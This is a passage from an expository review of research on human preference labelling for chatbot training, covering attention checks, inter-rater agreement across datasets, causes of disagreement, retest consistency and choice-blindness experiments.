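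Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 raters on Prolific and gave each of them nine pairs of responses to dubious requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border. Raters chose the safer response in each pair. Seven pairs were ordinary items and two were checks. For 45 raters, the checks were disguised golden questions, chosen because a reward model's confidence in the answer exceeded 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the item as an attention check and told them which response to select. All raters received a base payment and could earn a bonus half as large by getting both checks right.

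The measure of success was how well the checks separated good raters from bad ones on the seven ordinary items:

| Kind of check | Accuracy of raters who passed both checks | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that disguised questions are better at identifying careful raters. The difference is in that direction, but four points is less than a third of one question out of seven, and with 45 raters in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The experiment also doesn't show that a bonus improves anyone's work, because every rater was offered the same bonus.

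The two kinds of check also measure slightly different things. One instructed check told raters to select the response that explained how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media, although the task was to choose the safer response and the other option advised against it. An attentive rater who refused to endorse the harmful response would have failed. For the disguised golden questions, the reward model's safety criteria defined the correct answers and also helped to select the ordinary items, so a careful rater with unusual views about safety might do badly on both. For example, one item asked about ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material, and a sensible person might see no harm in the supposedly less safe response, which mentioned using works in the public domain. Some of the larger gap could therefore reflect shared values instead of attention.

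The two groups do not divide neatly into raters who read everything and raters who only guess. If every mistake on the ordinary items were a wrong coin-flip guess, the raters who passed the disguised questions would have guessed on about 16% of the ordinary items, and those who failed on about 38%. Passing two checks is weak evidence of attention, since someone who guessed on everything would pass both a quarter of the time.

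More golden questions would help, but less than ordinary statistics suggests. If a rater's effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging it would shrink exponentially as the number of questions n grew. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that a rater who knows about the test can instead ease off until they are just good enough to pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then falls only in proportion to

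$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Going from 10 golden questions to 100 would cut it by a factor of about 4.5. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred.

### From failed checks to wrong labels

Check failures suggest how much disagreement inattention could cause. Prolific participants in the four-platform comparison failed 7% of their checks. If a careless answer passes by luck half the time, they were inattentive 14% of the time. In the careful-or-guessing model, two raters with identical opinions who guessed that often would agree on 87% of items. That is well above the 63% to 77% in Casper and colleagues' survey, so inattention at that rate would leave much of the survey's disagreement unexplained. MTurk participants failed 24% of their checks, and the same calculation puts their inattention at 48% and their agreement at 64%, so carelessness at that rate could by itself account for nearly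 all the disagreement in the survey.

Developers' own raters may resemble neither group. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors, which should have removed many careless applicants. But comparing long technical answers all day is harder and more monotonous than spending five minutes on a survey about drones, so Krosnick's theory predicts more satisficing among contractors who do this work.

The calculation also assumes that people are as careful on ordinary items as on the checks. Golden questions are easy because they need a near-certain answer, while satisficing should be most common on hard items. If the 14% guessing rate applied only to the easier half of the items, and raters guessed on 60% of the harder half, like-minded raters would agree on about 72% of all items. That is within the range that projects report, and the raters would still fail only 7% of the checks. Raters who read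 everything and sincerely disagreed about the harder half could produce the same agreement rate, and they would probably pass the checks too.

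## How often raters agree with each other, and what they disagree about

The 63% to 77% agreement in Casper and colleagues' survey comes from early OpenAI and Anthropic projects. Newer datasets report figures from about 50% to nearly 80%. This wider range could arise without any change in how careful raters are, because projects differ in whom they compare and how they count ties. As the formulas for the careful-or-guessing model showed, an agreement rate can't distinguish guessing from divided opinion without repeated items. Researchers have therefore also examined the pairs that divide raters to learn what they disagree about.

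### Agreement in the main datasets

Three of the best-known public datasets come from NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters scored each response separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same responses, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected a larger set, partly from specialists in science, programming and languages. MultiPref (2024) has four labels for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from crowd workers and two from experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how often those experts agree. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement on 300 pairs. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), students relabeled 720 pairs from Anthropic's early data.

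| Labels | Year | Who judged the same item | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early OpenAI and Anthropic projects | Before 2025 (history) | Varies by project | Two-way choice | 63% to 77% |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | 2024 (history) | Crowd workers | Equal scores possible | Kappa 0.465, or 0.706 after review |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 (history) | Three to five crowd workers | No tie option | Kappa 0.489, or 0.878 after filtering |
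| MultiPref, analysed by Jha | 2024 labels, 2026 analysis | Two experts | Count as a third answer | 49.9% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | Two students | "None" counts as a third answer | 59% |
| *TaP* | 2025 | Pairs of human annotators | Offered as a third answer | Nearly 80% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Three to five raters, many of them specialists | No tie option | Kappa 0.890 after filtering |

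Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when raters agree only as much as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The version in the table weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

The highest kappas come from data in which the developers had already removed much of the disagreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were more than two points apart (a tenth of the total). That raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Then dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. They took the increase as a sign that removing outliers works, but the procedure would raise agreement even among people who guess. If five people each toss a coin, at least three will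 get the same result, so keeping three that match would give perfect agreement.

Ties account for some of the other differences. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, two raters gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and picked opposite responses on 19%. On the other 22%, one picked a response and the other said "none". Since "none" made up 20% of all labels, both raters must have chosen it on about 9% of pairs. When both raters picked a response, they agreed about 72% of the time, well within the older range. The 49.9% for MultiPref's experts also needs to be adjusted for ties. About 26% of MultiPref's labels are ties, according to *ResponseRank*, so two people answering independently in those proportions would match a little over a third of the time, rather than the half expected without ties.

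Jha also compared MultiPref's experts with its crowd workers. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A difference in expertise or outlook could explain this, but so could chance. If every rater had the same 80% chance of choosing the better response and nobody chose a tie, the groups would choose opposite winners on about 11% of such pairs.

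Jha also found that expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of pairs when the two models being compared were close in quality, and on 51% when they were far apart. If raters shared a standard and mostly erred on close calls, disagreement should have fallen as the gap grew. However, the gap is in the models' overall quality, and a weaker model can still give the better answer to a particular prompt.

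### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of what raters disagree about. The researchers obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels for items left out of the published HelpSteer2 because raters disagreed too much. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. MultiPref's raters had marked their preferences as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's raters had scored each response from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

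Zhang and colleagues studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the shares in each column add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | Example of what divided raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other plays the part | 20% | 22% |
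| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How technical an account of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
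| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to help with a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | How to push back on a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Faults in the responses | Two doubtful answers to a question in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences, not their errors. More than 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or how raters read an underspecified prompt. But none of the ten causes on their list is careless rating, so it has no share in these figures. The "errors" class covers hallucinations and other faults in the responses, which some raters missed or took less seriously than others.

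The list also explains less of the disagreement than the percentages suggest. Zhang and colleagues coded pairs on which raters disagreed, but most pairs of chatbot responses differ in length, even when raters agree. If length differences were just as common among the agreed pairs, they would not explain the disagreement. Even where length did cause a disagreement, haste could be involved, since length is an easy shortcut for a hurried rater. When three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, they often disagreed about the exact set of causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

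Still, the results suggest that ideology does not explain most disputed labels. A rater's preference for short answers may last for years, but it has little to do with politics or morals. Disagreements about safety and refusals are the most likely to involve moral or political commitments, and they are common in MultiPref but almost absent from HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection designed to test for harmful responses, which probably explains much of the difference. How much rater values seem to matter therefore depends partly on which prompts a developer chooses.

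### The same pairs in another format

Dsouza and Kovatchev varied the labeling conditions to see what would change the labels, which reading disputed pairs afterwards cannot show. They gave 33 graduate students in computer science 40 prompts each, with two responses per prompt. In one format, the students rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose one of the two responses, or neither, and recorded how much better the chosen one was. Each student did both tasks on the same material, at different times and in a different order. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

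The format hardly affected how much the students agreed overall, with a kappa of 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for choices inferred from the ratings. It did change which items they disagreed on. The sets of sharply disputed items in the two formats had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that an item's difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the item itself.

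The low overlap is some evidence against steady values as the main cause of the sharp disputes. If values had caused most of them, the same two students should have disagreed sharply over the same items both times, unless the format changed what they paid attention to. But the overlap compares two different kinds of dispute. In the rating task, a sharp dispute meant that two students scored a response at least three points apart. A harsh marker and a lenient one can easily differ that much while agreeing about which response is better.

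The students were not very consistent with themselves, either. A student's direct choice matched the one implied by their own ratings 60% of the time, while two different students' direct choices matched 59% of the time. The difference in kappa is larger, at 0.50 against 0.40. No student repeated a task in the same format, so the study cannot separate the effect of the format from guessing or changes of mind.

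Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the pairs, and the items the models disagreed with one another on were almost never the ones people disagreed on. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the opposite when models and people classified texts using a codebook. The models disagreed with people, and with one another, mainly on texts that human coders also disputed, which suggests that the texts or the codebook were ambiguous. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. When everyone applies the same written categories, unclear texts are easier to spot, but people judging undefined "quality" can disagree about almost anything. Another possible explanation is that Dsouza and Kovatchev used small models, with at most eight billion parameters.

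Ratings may also depend on which vendor manages the raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one vendor mostly called a response "better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, although the two groups also worked on different prompts.

### Beliefs about what the model can do

Two attentive raters with the same values may still disagree because they have different expectations of how the model will behave. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly would prefer the cliff road, while one who thinks it might slip would prefer the longer road. The paper's model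 of how raters choose has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but a clip's score depends on how the rater imagines the car would drive after the clip ends.

Dandekar and colleagues tested this with clips from a driving simulator. They recruited 259 people on Prolific, of whom 146 passed the attention and quality checks. The final analysis covered 46 people in each of three groups. One group watched a video of a car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, in which the car covered the same route either faster or more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015).

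The effect was small. A random person from the crash group gave more cautious answers than a random person from the safe-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that people said they were extremely confident about. The experiment shows that a simple video can shift preferences, but not that mistaken beliefs distort many ordinary labels.

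The study also did not involve chatbots, though a similar effect is plausible with them. A rater who thinks a chatbot often invents its sources might choose a cautious answer that a more trusting rater finds evasive. Someone who reads the two answers later could easily mistake this disagreement for a difference in taste or values. More time would not necessarily help these raters agree, but accurate information about the model might. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the model's known limitations.

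Such a label can be an error by the rater's own standard, because a rater who knew the car's real abilities would have chosen differently. Dandekar and colleagues measured how such mistaken assumptions affect a trained agent's performance in a simulated grid with two cliff squares. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated rater assumed it did. At three of the four levels of randomness, the agent performed best when the rater's assumption was correct. But the agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better when the rater assumed it never did.

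### When more than one answer is acceptable

Raters may also disagree because they find both responses acceptable but have to choose one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians about responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support. Chua and colleagues argue that training on a single winner discards answers that most raters accept. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

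Random acceptance could have produced a figure close to the 79%. The raters accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found no significant link between how many responses a person accepted and how often that person sided with the majority, but with only 20 people, this is weak evidence. The written reasons are better evidence that people were thinking, since the published examples give coherent grounds for accepting more than one answer.

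Raters in the study never had to choose between two responses, so the study does not directly show that people who accept the same answers would pick different ones. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often this could happen. If each set of three responses is split into its three possible pairs, raters accepted both responses in about 41% of the pairs and rejected both in about 11%. So in roughly half of all pairs, raters forced to choose would have needed some basis other than whether a response was acceptable. Some would have had a real preference anyway, and others might have chosen at random. The share could be quite different for everyday prompts, because Chua and colleagues chose subjects on which a person's background might affect the answer.

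### What agreement rates leave open

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact. For instance, raters from different cultures may disagree about a vague prompt, and clearer instructions might then remove what looked like a disagreement about values. Researchers who assign causes afterwards have to choose among these explanations using only the text and the labels. They can often work out what a thoughtful person might have disliked about a response, but they can't tell whether the rater read it.

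For that reason, inattention could explain even the 39% of MultiPref pairs on which raters diverged. Suppose that all four raters of a pair would agree after careful reading, but each guesses on 23% of pairs. Ignoring ties, they would split on about 39% of pairs. A later reader would still find differences in length, format and tone that seemed to explain the split.

High agreement can also be misleading, since raters may agree because they share a bias. In *TaP*, for example, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, most pairs of models had a kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with the human labels. A developer who judged labels by agreement alone would have preferred the models' labels, whether or not they reflected what people wanted.

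Human raters can also share a bias toward one position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the response shown second won 41.6% of the comparisons and the one shown first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have appeared second more often, or that raters may have favoured whichever response they read last. Repeating the pairs in swapped order could distinguish between these explanations, whereas a higher agreement rate would be compatible with both.

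## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Few preference datasets contain repeated items, but several studies from 2026 either found accidental repeats in existing data or asked raters the same question again. In the careful-or-guessing model, raters who contradict themselves must have guessed at least once. Survey researchers have long suspected that people can also contradict themselves because they have no settled answer to a question, even when they read it carefully.

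### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions asked at different times. On several issues the earlier and later answers were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many respondents had no opinion to report. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a great deal when the form offers a "don't know" option.

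The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking of the options, so they construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone may choose one option over another but give the second a higher score when rating them separately, or react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. In the minimum wage example, a rater who has just labelled a biased answer might sincerely prefer response A for its neutrality, but after a run of evasive answers might just as sincerely prefer B for taking a position.

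Neither idea is a version of inattention, since the rater may have read every word, and neither is a version of ideology, since the rater has no commitment that settles the matter. The explanations make different predictions:

| Cause of the label | Same item shown again | Same item in other words or another context | More time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Often changes | Often changes | Becomes more stable |
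| Non-attitude | Often changes | Often changes | Changes little, since there is no opinion to find |
| Constructed preference | Fairly stable if the context is the same | Shifts in a predictable direction | May settle or may shift again |
| Rater values | Stable | Stable | Stable |

Showing a rater the same item again therefore cannot separate inattention from a non-attitude, which is the lack of a settled opinion. It is more useful for testing whether an answer reflects the rater's values, because a commitment that has lasted for years should not reverse within a few days.

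### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They searched two existing datasets for people who had scored similar items differently. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with chatbots and scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored 150 requests from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be if a chatbot helped.

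Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. They chose 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's own scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). However, about 32% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie more than one standard deviation from the average, so a one-standard-deviation threshold would flag around a third of pairs whether the shifts were large or small. The size of the threshold is more informative than the percentage because it shows that shifts of about 15 points are normal on these scales. Kirk and colleagues concede that scoring on a slider adds some noise within each person's ratings.

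Many of the flagged pairs were not repeats. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, the rater was consistent in 106 of the 240 cases with large gaps, giving the more harmful request a clearly higher score. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 flagged pairs had both the same prompt and the same response.

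The appendix also gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. PRISM raters saw responses from up to four models to each opening prompt, so many of these pairs are probably different answers to the same question, which a rater has good reason to score differently.

The three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning provide a better test. On 16.7% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart, but the rate varied a great deal by subject:

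| Subject of the two requests | Average scores for the two wordings | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Running a nuclear reactor past its safety limits | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater gave the first wording of the reactor request 100 and the second 0.

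### Whether lapses of attention explain the gaps

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that raters were inattentive by saying that the inconsistency persists among those who pass attention checks. Their appendices don't analyze this separately, but the PluriHarms data support it. Li and colleagues included three checks that told raters to give a score within a stated range, and excluded the eight of 108 participants who failed any of them. The remaining 100 also gave average scores of 92 to plainly harmful requests and 7 to plainly harmless ones.

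The published numbers give a rough estimate of how often these raters guessed. If each check accepted a fifth of the scale, as the published example did, and a guess was equally likely to land anywhere on it, raters who guessed on 3% of items would pass all three checks about 93% of the time, which matches the share who passed. The Goldman Sachs pair gives nearly the same estimate. There is a 64% chance that a random score would be more than 30 points from the usual score of 6, so a 5% rate of large gaps corresponds to guessing on about 4% of items. Raters would have had to guess about 30% of the time to produce the gaps on the other two pairs.

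Guessing at a constant low rate therefore doesn't explain the gaps on the two technical subjects. Raters may have had no view on how dangerous the information was, or lacked the expertise to form one. They may also have stopped trying when the text became difficult, as Krosnick's theory of satisficing predicts. Three easy checks would not have caught that.

The wording seems to have affected the scores for the reactor pair, since the averages differ by 15 points and random lapses would have left them about equal. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a constructed preference. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may reasonably have thought that ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity sounded worse than maximising power output. A hurried rater who reacted to the word "alarms" would also have scored the first version higher.

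### Forty-four identical repeats

PRISM also contains cases in which one person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 such cases with a gap of at least 15 points, read each one, and assigned it to a cause:

| Cause assigned | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
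| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as confusion about the task | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63 and 85 |

These are percentages of the large gaps, not of all repeats. The paper does not report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases cannot show how often raters contradicted themselves.

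The classification also depends heavily on the subject of each exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so they classed all 18 inconsistent scores on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They classed none of the cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks that way. This interpretation is reasonable, but they based it only on the text of the exchanges. They acknowledge that they could not observe what the raters were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

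Inattention could explain many of the same cases. Someone who moves the slider without reading will also score a greeting 10 one time and 100 the next. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which is hard to hit by chance on a slider that hides its number. If the slider started in the middle, some raters may have left it there.

Some of the 44 cases may come from a single occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, and for an exchange as short as "Hello" they could easily be identical. A rater who liked one and ignored the other would appear to have changed their mind.

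### Whether inconsistent raters lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is not just random noise, because less consistent raters tended to judge more leniently. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across raters, inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65.

Random noise can produce a lean of this kind when the true average is far from the middle of the scale, but the actual scores seem too low for that explanation. Guesses on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, so if careful raters averaged 75, people who guessed half the time would average 62.5, a gap of 12.5 points. For guessing on half the items to explain the observed gap, the overall average would have to be near 70. The 14 requests with published averages have a mean of about 55. If that is typical of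 the full set, the more consistent half averaged about 62 and the less consistent half about 49, and guesses centred on 50 could not have pulled the second group below 50. The 14 requests are not a random sample, so this is only a rough test, but the result is consistent with Ghafouri and colleagues' claim.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because it does not compare two scores for the same request. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as harm to children or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

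$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones within a theme will have a higher ratio. A strict rater who scores nearly every request about harm to children close to 100 will have a lower ratio for that theme, because those scores barely vary. Strictness alone could therefore make raters look consistent and produce at least part of the correlation, even if every rater's answers were stable.

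Using the same measure, the paper reports its most striking figure, that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the simulation used all 150 requests, filtering changed 11% of the verdicts, and the reported 18.6% is close to the total for both comparisons, 28 out of 150. Even the smaller effect would matter to a developer, but it reflects the difference between strict and lenient groups more than the effect of unstable answers.

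Raters' politics hardly predicted the ratio. In a model covering 97 raters, the coefficient for political position was −0.015 (standard error 0.012), and age, education, income and religion were no better as predictors. The theme of the requests accounted for over four times as much variance as differences between raters did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers cannot screen out inconsistency by selecting certain kinds of raters.

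This is weak evidence about ideology as a source of error, because a liberal and a conservative could give opposite scores and each still be consistent. A single left-to-right scale would also miss it if people at both ends were more consistent than those in the middle.

### Raters who did not notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested raters with a method from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. In the original experiments, psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly gave them the one they had rejected. Participants immediately noticed the swap only 13% of the time.

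Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and showed each 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's early data. After some choices, Wu showed the rater one response, described it as the one they had chosen, and asked why they had preferred it. On four trials per person, it was the response they had rejected. Raters pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 raters reported none.

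Wu's swap experiment doesn't measure how many labels would change if raters chose again, because they made their choices before the swap and Wu never asked them to repeat them. A rater who fails to notice a swap may still make the same choice a second time, just as someone who forgets which of two hotels they booked may pick the same one again. Wu leaves testing repeated choices to future work.

The reasons people gave suggest that many remembered more than the 91% figure implies:

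| What the written reason referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An explicit objection that this was not the response they chose | 9% |
| Details of the response they had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the response they had rejected | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, raters defended their original choice while looking at the other response. Nine people described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end, although they hadn't objected to any swap when it happened. Some may have assumed the website had made a mistake, and others may not have wanted to risk their pay by complaining. Wu also coded strictly, counting a rater who only criticised the displayed response as not having noticed.

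The 21% who praised the response they had rejected are better evidence for constructed preferences. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the rater called it "specific and accurate". People who can find reasons for either response may not have had a firm preference. Or they may have read both too quickly to remember them, or found both acceptable.

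Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs may have been close calls. In earlier studies that Wu cites, people noticed 33% to 50% of swaps when the answers concerned their own moral and political attitudes. The methods differ, but the contrast fits the idea that people hold such attitudes more firmly than opinions about unfamiliar chatbot responses.

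Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, but the corruption rates were not estimates of how often people change their minds.

### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest of preference labels. Participants compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

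| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

About a third of the labels changed within three days, even though these participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Not all of the changes were full reversals, since participants could also answer that the two responses were about the same. Some changes may also have been reasonable, because a person who needed travel advice on Monday may want something different from it on Thursday.

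Raters repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, as you would expect if people can tell when they are unsure. The researchers used only the "much better" labels to build and test their model. But with so few comparisons, the 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. If the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, the overall rate of repeated answers could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the true margin is wider because the comparisons came from only ten people.

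Taken at face value, a repeat rate of 68% is close to the 63% to 77% agreement between different people in Casper and colleagues' survey. If most disagreement came from steady values, people should agree with themselves much more often than with others. With a 68% repeat rate and 63% agreement between raters, the careful-or-guessing formulas give a split of about 92 to 8 among careful raters. With a 79% repeat rate, the upper end of the margin, the split would be about 83 to 17. These figures come from different tasks and people, so they only illustrate how much of the disagreement unstable answers could explain.

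A 68% repeat rate also has more than one interpretation. Ignoring ties, people would give the same answer twice 68% of the time if they had a firm preference on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%. They would also do so if they had a mild preference on every pair and chose the response they favoured 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that variable answers of the second kind carry useful information. Repeating the question would eventually reveal which response the rater favours, whereas on coin-flip pairs the rater favours neither.

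Even showing each pair a third time would not distinguish these cases, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. With four showings, all four answers would match 44% of the time in the first case and 41% in the second, so a developer would need a great many repeats to tell them apart.

### Steadier answers to a different question

Judgements about chatbot responses are sometimes more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, published in November 2026, Qiu, Hu and colleagues asked eight people to rate how similar two responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters judged overall similarity in one round, then similarity of meaning and of form in another. In each round, every rater saw three pairs a second time, with the two responses in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between.

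| Judgement | Same score on the repeat | Largest change | Pairs of different raters within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | One point | 78.1% |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | One point | 81.5% |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | One point | 84.1% |

The repeats came within the same round, perhaps ten minutes after the originals, so raters may have remembered some of their scores. Similarity is also easier to judge than quality, because the rater doesn't have to decide what matters in a good answer. These raters were probably more attentive than most, since they gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgements when shown two copies of the same response.

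Still, unlike the three-day retest, the study measured agreement within and between raters on the same task. No rater's score changed by more than one point on a repeat, but different raters' scores differed by more than one point on about a fifth of comparisons. For similarity of meaning, Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.33. Inattention is unlikely to explain most of that disagreement, since it would have made the repeat ratings inconsistent too.

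Politics is not a likely explanation either, because whether two descriptions of a graph mean the same thing is hardly a political question. The raters probably had different but steady ideas of what counts as similar. People may also understand "helpful" in different ways, with one rater looking for information and another for emotional support. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated items cannot reveal these differences, because each rater applies their own interpretation consistently. If steady raters disagreed about helpfulness, a developer would need to ask them what they took the word to mean before concluding that they held different values.

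## How much raters' politics and backgrounds move their labels

If values cause many of the consistent differences between raters, people with similar politics or backgrounds should give similar labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on chatbot responses in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people on Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

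The material was likely to divide people. Every prompt concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filters. The researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. They removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving the same rating throughout, so obvious carelessness should be rare in the data.

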